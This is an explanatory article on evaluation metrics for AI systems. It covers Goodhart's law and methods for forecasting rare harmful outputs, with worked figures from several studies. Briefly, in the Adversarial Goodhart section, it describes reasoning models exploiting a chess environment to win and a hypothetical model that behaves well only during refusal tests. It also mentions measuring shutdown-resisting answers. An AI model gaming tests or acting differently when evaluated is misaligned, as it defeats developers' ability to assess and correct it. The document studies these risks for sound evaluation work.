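# Choosing several evaluation metrics for AI systems: Goodhart's law and rare failures

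## Metrics, rare failures and Goodhart's law

An evaluation metric for an AI system is a score that stands in for something the developer wants but can seldom measure directly. For example, a developer may measure truthfulness by counting correct answers to a fixed list of questions, and safety by counting refusals of dangerous requests. Developers use these scores to predict how a system will behave in public, but also to choose which versions to keep and to train systems to score better. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a score tends to become a less reliable predictor when it is used to select or train systems in this way.

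Rare failures make metrics harder to choose. A chat model that gives one harmful answer in a million has about a 99% chance of giving none in a test of 10,000 questions. If the public then asks it ten million questions a day, it will give about ten harmful answers a day. Because the test seldom shows the failure, the developer has to infer it from scores for other things, so the choice of those scores matters a great deal.

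### A running example

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate versions of a chat model and will release one of them. Three metrics guide the choice:

- a helpfulness score from a reward model, which is a model that has learned from human preferences between answers and can then score new answers by itself;
- the pass rate on refusal tests, a fixed set of dangerous requests that the chat model ought to turn down;
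- a factuality score from a judge model, a language model with instructions to grade another model's answers.

The failure that the developer fears is the one harmful answer in a million, and none of the three scores measures it directly.

The goal, G, is what the developer wants from the system. Each score is a proxy metric, M, and the error is the difference between the two, so M = G + error. Some of the error is sampling noise, because a different set of 500 questions would have given a slightly different score. The rest is systematic. It arises because the metric measures something slightly different from the goal, so asking more questions doesn't remove it.

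Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, retell a medical case of systematic error. Researchers looked for the entries in electronic medical records that best predict a stroke, and accidental injuries and colonoscopies ranked near the top. The data recorded billing codes for strokes rather than strokes themselves, and a patient gets such a code only after seeing a doctor and having the right tests. The model had therefore largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care.

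All three metrics in the example have this kind of error. A reward model learns from a limited sample of feedback, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out that it misses people's real preferences for the same reasons that any trained model misses its objective. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a judge model with no access to real outcomes may come to reward fluency, and measures this drift by how often the judge passes work that failed. The refusal tests contain only requests that somebody thought to write down.

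### Tails, selection pressure and Pareto fronts

The tail of a distribution is its rare, extreme part. The tail of scores contains the few versions, out of the 1,000, with the highest metric scores. The tail of errors contains the cases where a metric most overstates how well the goal is met. The tail of harmful behaviour contains the handful of answers that do serious damage, among the millions that a single version will give.

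The tail of scores is different from the tail of harmful behaviour, though the two are easily confused. A version with the highest score in the developer's table can still answer harmfully once in every hundred thousand questions. Whether high-scoring versions do more or less rare harm than average ones is an empirical question.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise. Formally, X has a heavy upper tail if $e^{tx}\,P(X > x)$ grows without limit as x increases, for every $t > 0$. The bell curve is light-tailed, and a value more than six standard deviations above its mean is over a million times rarer than a value more than three above. A power law with $P(X > x) = 1/x^2$ (for x above 1) is heavy-tailed, and a value above six is only four times rarer than a value above three. Heavy-tailed error is the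 condition for the most severe Goodhart effects.

Selection pressure is how hard someone chooses or trains for a high score. Its simplest form is best-of-n: drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Picking the top-scoring one of the 1,000 versions is best-of-n with n = 1,000. A developer can also apply it to single answers by having the model write n replies to a question and showing the user only the top-scoring one.

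Training adjusts the model little by little towards higher scores, so there is no n to count. Researchers often measure instead how far the model has moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here Q(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, P(y) is the probability that the trained model gives it, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely training has made each answer. It is zero if the two models behave identically.

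KL divergence is insensitive to changes in rare failures. If training raised the chance of a harmful answer a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and left the proportions among all other answers unchanged, the KL divergence would be about 0.0004. By comparison, best-of-1,000 sampling on single answers gives about 5.9, by the standard formula $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

With several metrics there may be no single best version. One version Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one, and the Pareto front is the set of versions that nothing dominates. Four invented versions:

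| Version | Helpfulness | Refusal tests passed | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | 98% | 84 |
| B | 7.1 | 98% | 81 |
| C | 7.9 | 95% | 80 |
| D | 6.8 | 99% | 88 |

A dominates B because they tie on the refusal tests and A does better on the rest. None of A, C and D dominates another, so they make up the Pareto front. Choosing among them takes further judgement about what matters. Fronts tend to grow as metrics are added.

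### Where the law comes from

In the early 1970s central banks adopted targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described the British version, which the authorities introduced in 1971 and found difficult to operate. By 1975 many of the statistical relationships had broken down, and those for the measures chosen as targets had broken down worst, according to *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog.

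At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern seen in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The blog's account describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. That is consistent with what Goodhart told an interviewer in Radix UK's *Big data*.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that the American psychologist Donald Campbell had a similar law, arguably before Goodhart. Campbell held that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a school programme paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers. Campbell assumed that using several imperfect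 indicators together would reduce the problem, though he knew of at least one colleague who doubted it.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Training a neural network means adjusting it to reduce a number called the loss, so, as Thomas and Uminsky observe, the measure is the target by definition. Goodhart's law also affects benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, in less direct ways. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists training on public data that include the test items, selective reporting, and tuning to raters' tastes.

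### Four ways for a metric to fail

Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four. In their simple setting, a regulator (in the example, the developer) cannot observe the goal G, so it keeps only candidates whose metric M is above some threshold.

**Regressional Goodhart** is the effect of noise. If M equals G plus a normally distributed error, a version with a very high M probably has both a high G and a positive error, so its G is predictably lower than its M. The top helpfulness score, for example, is due partly to the version's helpfulness and partly to the reward model overrating it. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

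The disappointment is avoidable in principle. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, recommend a Bayesian estimate, which pulls each score towards the typical value. This usually corrects the forecast without finding a better candidate, but sometimes it does find one. For example, if G has mean 0 and variance 1, and the metric is always off by exactly 10, up or down with even odds, then a score of 11 almost certainly means a G of 1, while a score of −7.5 almost certainly means a G of 2.5, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice. The method requires knowing how the errors are distributed, which a developer with a reward model generally doesn't know.

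**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection pushes a metric to values where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The metric may have been a simplification that worked well enough in the ordinary range, or the relationship itself may change at some point, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. In the example, a higher score on the refusal tests may reflect better judgement up to a pass rate of, say, 98%, while the versions that score above that are the ones that refuse anything mentioning chemistry. Demski and Garrabrant stress that weak selection may give no warning of this.

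**Causal Goodhart** requires an intervention on a metric that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. Suppose the developer notices that versions with higher refusal scores do less harm in use, so it adds the test requests to the training data. The scores rise, but harm in use may not fall, because the training acted on the score and may have left unchanged the general caution that used to produce it. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler case with two tests, where a teacher drills pupils in test-taking, a skill that helps on both. Afterwards the two sets of marks are likely to correlate less than before, so each is a poorer guide to the other.

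**Adversarial Goodhart** involves another party with its own goals. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the developer selects on M = G + X, where X is an error centred on zero. An outsider who knows this and wants some other quality, H, picks candidates for which the product H·X is high. This product is uncorrelated with H across all candidates, but X is mostly positive among those the developer keeps, so there a high product goes with a high H. The developer's selection therefore delivers what the outsider wanted. For example, a data supplier that wants the chat model to recommend its products, and knows that the reward model overrates long answers, could put the recommendations in long answers.

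The other party may also be the system itself. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models told to beat a chess engine often exploited flaws in the chess environment to register a win. Demski and Garrabrant argue that selection alone can turn up such systems, because a large enough search space is bound to contain some that carry out adversarial strategies. These would have no reason to start until testing was over. A version that recognised the refusal tests and behaved well only during them would get a perfect score.

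Demski and Garrabrant expect the four variants to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. A developer who has selected among ten versions and met only ordinary noise has therefore learned little about a search through a million. It is also hard to tell which mechanism caused a given failure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats known faults of language models, such as a preference for wordy answers, only as candidate analogues of the four variants. The scheme helps people design tests but does not diagnose failures.

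All of this concerns a single metric. Manheim and Garrabrant say in a footnote that several metrics follow similar dynamics, but they don't argue for the claim. People who give practical advice are more hopeful about using several metrics. Thomas and Uminsky recommend a slate of metrics because several are much harder to game at once. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same advice for language models.

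Yet in one case from Thomas and Uminsky's own survey, using several metrics gave little protection against gaming. Essay-grading software, which at least 22 American states were using, mainly measures sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar. Computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words scores well because none of these metrics depends on the essay making sense.

### Prediction, selection and training

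Whether a set of metrics is good enough for rare failures is really three questions, and evidence on one rarely settles another.

- **Prediction:** for a fixed system, how well do the metrics forecast the failures?
- **Selection:** once the developer has picked the best scorer among many fixed systems, does the forecast for that system still hold?
- **Training:** when the developer trains a system to raise the metrics, do the failures themselves change in frequency, severity or location? Call such a change tail drift.

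Selection can make a forecast wrong without changing any system. Suppose all 1,000 versions answer 1% of dangerous requests harmfully, and the refusal tests contain 500 requests. A version fails five on average. The chance that a given version fails none is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.66%, so about six or seven of the 1,000 should fail none by luck, and the developer will choose one of those. Its measured failure rate will be zero, although its true rate is still 1%. Choosing the version for its score biases the estimate, which would have been unbiased if the developer had picked that version before testing.

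Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse, or the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives its expected size, leaving aside a term that is zero when the test set is fresh:

$$\text{overstatement} = (1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is how far above the average the best of K candidates is expected to score, in standard deviations. For 1,000 candidates with normally distributed scores, $\kappa_K$ is about 3.24. If half the variance reflects real differences, the winner's expected lead over the average is about 3.24 standard deviations as measured, of which 1.62 is real.

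That is a mild case, since the winner is still a good choice. The same paper considers a change that makes a system worse by an amount e. The developer measures the change with noise of standard deviation e and accepts it only if it looks like an improvement. Among accepted changes, the measurement is too high by about 1.53e on average, so a loss of e looks like a gain of about 0.5e.

Statistical correction and fresh test questions address some of these problems. In the simulations in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), correction makes winning scores less inflated, but two models half a percentage point apart are still hard to rank.

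Systematic error is harder to remove, because it can persist on fresh data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case, about choosing treatments, in which the predictive model is accurate and calibrated and the analysts properly split their data. Even so, none of the promised benefit is real, because optimisation leads to a region where data are sparse and the model is wrong. Something similar happens with chat models when a judge gives high scores to fluent falsehoods. The version that wins on the first batch of questions will tend to win on the next batch too. A held-out metric, which the developer uses for neither selection nor training, is a better check, provided it does not share the judge's bias.

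Training a system against the refusal tests can change the system itself. Harmful answers may become rarer, or they may move to requests unlike any in the tests. A lower score than expected on fresh questions cannot show which has happened, because luck in selecting a version can also cause it. Establishing tail drift requires measuring the same rare failures in the model before and after training.

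## How the choice of metric changes a forecast of rare failures

Suppose the developer has picked one version of the chat model and will not train it any further. The remaining problem is to predict from test results how often the model will fail in public use. The forecast depends on what the developer counts as a failure and how it measures failures, and these choices often change the forecast by a factor of ten or more.

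### What a clean test rules out

The simplest case is a test with no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the n test answers are independent, the chance of a clean test is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still give a clean test 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound on p:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test of 10,000 answers finds no harmful answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%. A model that failed at that rate would give about 3,000 harmful answers a day at the running example's ten million daily queries. The developer would need about three million answers, none of them harmful, to lower the bound to the example's true rate of one in a million.

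If one in a million answers is harmful, a million queries produce one harmful answer on average, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

The bound assumes that the test questions resemble the questions the public asks and that the grader catches every failure. It also doesn't account for how likely the model was to refuse, so a refusal that was nearly certain counts the same as one that happened by luck.

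### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of that information in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The group is based mainly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A chat model samples its answers, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested. Two queries that both drew a refusal in the test may have elicitation probabilities of one in a billion and one in a hundred. A developer who knows these probabilities can anticipate harmful answers before any have appeared.

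The method has five steps:

1. Estimate p for each of m test queries.
2. Turn each p into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. The score rises with p, and any score converts back to a valid probability. For example, p = 10⁻⁶ gives −2.63, p = 10⁻⁴ gives −2.22 and p = 0.5 gives 0.37.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of queries scored at least that high. Among 1,000 queries, the highest score marks the top 0.1% and the tenth highest marks the top 1%.
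4. Fit a straight line by least squares to the logarithm of that share, S, against the score: $\ln S = a\psi + b$.
5. Extend the line to the scale of deployment. The score of the top 1/n of queries is $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$, and the corresponding probability is $p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. For one of these families, the Gumbel, the logarithm of the tail share is a straight line once the scores are high enough. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores belong to this family, partly by analogy with training. Searching more queries for a high p is a kind of optimisation, and the losses of language models fall along a similar curve as training continues.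 The theory doesn't guarantee that the ten highest scores out of 1,000 are high enough for the line to be straight, so the method has to be tested by experiment.

The line gives forecasts of three quantities:

- Worst-query risk is the highest p among n deployment queries. The forecast is simply $p_n$.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p is above some threshold, such as 0.5. The forecast is 1/n for the n at which $p_n$ reaches the threshold.
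- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when each of n queries gets a single answer, $1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$. Jones and colleagues compute it by simulation, drawing most of the $p_i$ from the measured values and the most extreme ones from the line.

The three metrics can differ widely for the same model. If a million queries each had a p of one in a million, the worst-query risk would be one in a million and the behaviour frequency would be zero, yet the aggregate risk would be 63%. Worst-query risk is the relevant metric for a developer who worries about a single prompt that strangers could share. If one harmful answer to any query would be a disaster, aggregate risk is more relevant.

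### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that rarely refuses requests wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, meant to draw out instructions. The researchers then used between 100 and 1,000 of these queries to forecast how four Claude models would respond to tens of thousands of others. They compared their forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries rather than the riskiest ones.

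| Forecast | Proxy for harm | Gumbel-tail error | Log-normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | A specific output | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | A keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | A specific output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The errors are averages in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50 and an error of 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The Gumbel-tail forecasts are clearly better but still crude. For worst-query risk, they were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so some of the others must have been very far off.

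The direction of the error also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal baseline did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues consider both biased, since an unbiased method would underestimate about half the time.

The Gumbel-tail method fits a line to only ten data points, so its forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the test set. Averaging the behaviour-frequency forecasts from many random test sets cut the method's error from 0.8 to about 0.4, while the baseline's error hardly changed. About half of the Gumbel-tail error was therefore due to chance in the selection of queries. A developer with one test set can't average this error away, but a larger set helps. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the worst-query error by 0.68 powers of ten.

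The other main limit is that the test and deployment queries came from the same source. Real users rephrase a request after a refusal and find new uses for a model, and Jones and colleagues did not test such shifts. Their deployments were also at most 1,000 times larger than their test sets, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to ten million a day is a factor of 10,000. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) later extended the approach to agents, which are models that act through software tools. It forecasts the worst risk score in deployment from a small set of new tasks.

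### Three proxies for harm

An elicitation probability depends on what counts as a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues used three proxies.

The metric that takes the least compute is the probability that the model outputs one specific sentence of harmful instructions. It can be calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens (words or parts of words), without sampling any outputs. But it doesn't count the same instructions in other words, so it can be far below the true chance of harm.

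The keyword proxy is the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the query and the part of the sentence before the word. It takes just as little compute and gives higher values. It corresponds to a case where an attacker can write the start of the model's answer and let the model continue, which not every interface allows.

Repeated sampling draws many free-form answers to each query and counts the share that contain the keyword anywhere. This metric is the closest to what the developer wants to know, but it takes by far the most compute. It is still a proxy, since a refusal that named the ingredient in a warning would count as harmful.

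Jones and colleagues tested repeated sampling in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries. The method's forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that no deployment query would be worse than the worst test query gave an error of 0.47 powers of ten. When p stayed below 0.5 in the test but rose above it in deployment, the method predicted the crossing 75% of the time.

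It is unfair to compare these figures with the 1.7 for specific outputs, though they look much better. With at most 500 answers per query, sampling can't measure probabilities much below one in 500, so the forecasts concerned fairly large probabilities, which leave less room for an error of several powers of ten.

### What a proxy that reads ten times higher does

The choice of proxy affects the forecast. Suppose the developer tests 1,000 queries, and a low-reading proxy gives elicitation probabilities of 10⁻⁶ for the top 1% and 10⁻⁴ for the top 0.1%. We draw the line through these two points instead of fitting all ten, to simplify the arithmetic.

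When the queries become ten times rarer, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the score follows a straight line, −ln p keeps falling by a third with each further factor of ten. At one query in 100,000, −ln p is 4.09 and p is about 0.017.

A proxy that reads high might give probabilities ten times as large at both points, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Then −ln p falls from 11.5 to 6.9, a drop of 40%. If it keeps shrinking by 40% at each step, it reaches 2.49 at one query in 100,000, where p is about 0.083.

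| Share of queries | Low-reading proxy | High-reading proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 0.0022 | 0.016 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 0.017 | 0.083 |
| Top 0.0001% (forecast) | 0.065 | 0.22 |

At 100,000 queries, a proxy whose values are ten times higher gives a worst-query forecast that is only five times higher, because no probability can exceed 1.

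For behaviour frequency, the gap between the proxies widens instead. The line reaches p = 0.5 at about one query in 2.4 billion with the low-reading proxy and about one in 32 million with the high-reading proxy. At ten million queries a day, a query that breaks the model half the time would appear about every eight months by the first estimate and every three days by the second. Both intervals rest on extrapolation far beyond the experiments, but they show how strongly the frequency depends on the slope of the line, which changes with the proxy. Jones and colleagues saw a similar effect in their baseline, where moderate underestimates of the extreme probabilities became extreme underestimates of behaviour frequency.

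Combining questions into one metric also changes which forecasting method works best. In a second set of experiments, Jones and colleagues wrote roughly 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that adapt a model to a particular job. For each prompt, they measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose a misaligned answer, such as resisting shutdown, to multiple-choice questions. On single questions, the Gumbel-tail method had an average error of 0.05 in worst-query risk, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

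When the researchers combined ten questions by taking their mean, geometric mean or minimum, most of that advantage disappeared. The errors were 0.07 and 0.06, or 0.10 and 0.14 in powers of ten. The baseline still underestimated the risk about 80% of the time. The advantage may have shrunk because a combination of ten questions has fewer extreme values than a single question, which makes typical system prompts a better guide to the worst ones. The combined metric also measures a different risk. If a system prompt makes the model certain to misbehave on one of the ten questions and never on the others, the mean is 0.1 and the minimum is zero.

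### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled on a much larger scale in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five fairly small open-weight models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without trying to trick the models. They first used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer. Then they drew 10,000 random answers to every request. A judge model graded all the answers.

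| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When each request was asked 10,000 times instead of 100, the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% to 74%. These are percentages of requests, not of answers. Asking N times mainly picks up requests whose chance of drawing a harmful answer on a single try is above roughly 1/N, so the larger N lowers the threshold for counting a request as dangerous from about 1% to about 0.01%.

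Angell and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure can change which model looks safer. They write that Llama-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, and to more after that. The table above doesn't show a reversal, because the two models tie at 1.6% (five requests each) under greedy decoding and the order of the other models is the same in both columns.

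A second table in the paper does support the claim. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Qwen2.5-7B gave a harmful answer to 17 requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 11. A gap of six requests is weak evidence, but a reversal of this kind could occur if Qwen has more requests with a fairly high elicitation probability and Llama has more with a very low one. Qwen would then be riskier for a user who asks a few times, and Llama for one who asks thousands of times.

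The judge's mistakes also build up as N grows. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would have a 63% chance of at least one flag in 10,000 answers to a request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the same problem in tests of attacks on models, where one flagged answer usually counts as a success. In one comparison, an attack that works by making many attempts had the highest success rate, but it had the lowest after correction for the judge's false alarms.

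If false alarms were equally likely for every answer, Olmo's 17.9% would mean that the judge wrongly flagged at most about one answer in 50,000, far too few to explain Llama's 74%. But a judge may not treat all models alike. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) works through a case in which one judge gives two equally safe systems expected attack success rates of 46% and 60%, because it makes different mistakes on each. It also cites a report that judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer as harmful. So the rise from 1.6% to 74% is too large to dismiss, but the exact size of the second figure depends on the judge.

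Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also estimated the probabilities by importance sampling. This method samples from an altered model that gives harmful answers more often, and weights each answer to correct for the alteration. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with direct sampling to reach the same accuracy. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if the altered model seldom fails in one of the ways the original does, the estimate either leaves out that kind of failure or jumps when an answer with a very large weight turns up.

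Because these estimates take less compute, Angell and colleagues could test how much wording matters. They had another model write 25 plain paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt at trickery. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% in the worst paraphrase. In a subset of 100 requests, 11% drew a harmful answer within 100 samples in the original wording, and 61% did in the worst wording. The worst of 25 paraphrases will look worse than a single original, so this doesn't show that paraphrasing raises the risk on average. But an elicitation probability applies only to one exact wording, so a benchmark with one wording per request can miss most of the danger.

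The researchers also forecast worst-query risk on unseen requests, using 30% of the paraphrases to predict the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a p of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. The forecasts matched well, but the test was easy because a random split leaves paraphrases of the same request on both sides. Unlike the Gumbel-tail line, the formula with the measured F gives zero probability to any query worse than the worst test query.

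### When the ranking depends on the behaviour

A rare failure can waste computing power even when the answer's content is harmless. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) measures two such failures: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost without end. Its method, RARETRAP, estimates how likely each is for prompts drawn from an artificial distribution.

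Each prompt contains 40 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary of a small auxiliary model, so every model under test can face the same distribution of prompts. Few users would write anything like these prompts, and Eshra and colleagues present the results as controlled reference measures rather than estimates of how often the failures happen in use.

RARETRAP reaches rare answers in rounds. For answer length, it tries 1,000 prompts and keeps the 10% that draw the longest answers. The shortest of those answers sets a cut-off. RARETRAP then makes small random changes to the kept prompts to build a new set of 1,000, all with answers at least as long as the cut-off, and repeats. Each completed round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. For NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B, the cut-off rose from 637 tokens to 1,267, and 93% of the prompts in the next set drew answers of at least 20,000 tokens. The estimated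 probability of an answer that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.93, or 0.93%.

Eshra and colleagues checked RARETRAP against direct sampling in four cases. The average of five runs fell within the 95% interval each time. They don't claim that RARETRAP is accurate for probabilities much smaller than those they checked.

The main part of the study covers eight open-weight models. When the same auxiliary model supplies the prompts, the models rank in exactly the same order by length and by repetition. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because an answer stuck in a loop also tends to be long.

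Two newer models are exceptions to the pattern. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning has the lowest probability of an over-long answer of the ten models, at 0.13%, but its probability of a repetitive answer is 5.7%, only the fifth lowest. (The paper's text gives the lowest figure for length as 0.39%, which leaves out this model.) Nemotron-3.5-Lightning is less likely than Qwen3.8-27B to give an over-long answer but more likely to give a repetitive one, whichever of two auxiliary models is used. A developer choosing between them would have to decide which failure matters more.

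The estimates depend heavily on the prompts. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the probability of an over-long answer was 54.5% when the prompts came from its own vocabulary and 0.93% when they came from the common auxiliary model. Safeguards outside the model also affect the estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced over-long answers to only about 0.03% of prompts at its high reasoning setting, but its provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the prompts, which therefore couldn't lead to long answers.

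### Scoring the estimates

A developer choosing among several methods for estimating very small probabilities needs another metric to compare their accuracy. The choice of that metric again changes how the methods rank.

Squared error is a poor metric for forecasts of rare failures. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error about 80 times smaller than an estimate of one in 100,000, although zero is the more dangerous mistake. Comparing logarithms gives equal weight to overestimates and underestimates by the same factor, but the error is infinite when the estimate is zero. Estimates of zero are common in practice. In tests by Yang and colleagues on events with known probabilities, the sampling method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

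Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a family of losses that avoids both problems. With q as the true probability and $\hat q$ as the estimate, the loss is

$$B(q, \hat q) = \int_q^{\hat q} \frac{t - q}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent α sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. Parulekar and Liu multiply the loss by $q^{\alpha-2}$ to make it comparable across events of different rarity.

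If we ignore ε and set α to 1.5, the loss is 2.96 for an estimate that is ten times too low or ten times too high. When α is 2, the loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. For any α, the loss is a proper scoring rule, which means that an estimator minimises its expected loss by reporting its actual expectation.

Parulekar and Liu tried this on very small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a particular token being the model's top prediction for a random input, which had a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Earlier researchers had estimated the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times in that sample, so the reference values for the rarest events are rough.

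Two methods that use the model's internal activations did best, and their ranking depended on α. At α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's method, GA-AMLS, had the lower loss on two of the models and tied on the third. At α = 2, the older method, QLD, did better. QLD usually overestimates, while GA-AMLS's estimates are centred closer to the truth but vary more, and the loss at α = 2 penalises large underestimates very heavily. QLD would therefore better suit a developer that fears a missed failure much more than a false alarm. The ranking of the methods may not hold for chat models, because the models tested were tiny and none of the events was harmful.

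Yang and colleagues use another metric, the error in powers of ten that a method stays within in 95% of repeated runs. They chose it because an average over a limited number of runs can miss the rare, large errors that matter most. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, their method came within 1.2 powers of ten on average for events rarer than one in ten million.

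### Whether agreement makes a forecast safer

A developer might measure elicitation probabilities with several proxies and compare the forecasts. Agreement between them is better evidence against some errors than others. If one proxy might miss paraphrases, a second proxy that catches them is a useful check. But if all the proxies are applied to the same test queries, they share any error that comes from which queries happened to be sampled, or from differences between the test queries and those of real users. Judge models can also share mistakes.

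Experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that much of the error comes from chance in which queries were sampled. If so, a second set of queries would help more than a second proxy on the original set.

Metrics that agree on one kind of test may also be poor predictors of results on another kind. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared 13 AI agents under attacks through the data they read and attacks through the schema, the formal description of their tools. Of the 78 pairs of agents, 35 (44.9%, 95% interval 39.7% to 52.6%) changed order between the two kinds of attack. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs. Several proxies that all measured attacks through data could therefore agree perfectly and still be close to useless for predicting which agent is safer against attacks through the schema.

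Disagreement between proxies is most useful when the developer can trace it to a difference in what they measure. For example, the keyword proxy starts from an answer that has already begun to comply, while the specific-output proxy includes the chance that the model begins to comply. If the keyword proxy is high and the specific-output proxy is very low, the model's protection probably lies mostly in its opening words. That may be adequate in a chat window but not in an interface that lets users write the start of the answer.

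Judges may also disagree because they define harm differently. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), four judge models graded the same stored answers and produced different attack success rates. They differed on whether a program counts as a success if it has the runnable structure of an attack but lacks the harmful part. Averaging the four rates would hide this question, which the developer has to answer before any forecast of "harmful answers" has a clear meaning.

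Some disagreement between proxies comes only from the wording of the judge's instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) has a single judge model grade the same answers under 12 versions of its instructions, which can reveal this effect. If rewording alone changes the harmful rate as much as switching proxies does, the developer can learn little from the gap between the proxies.

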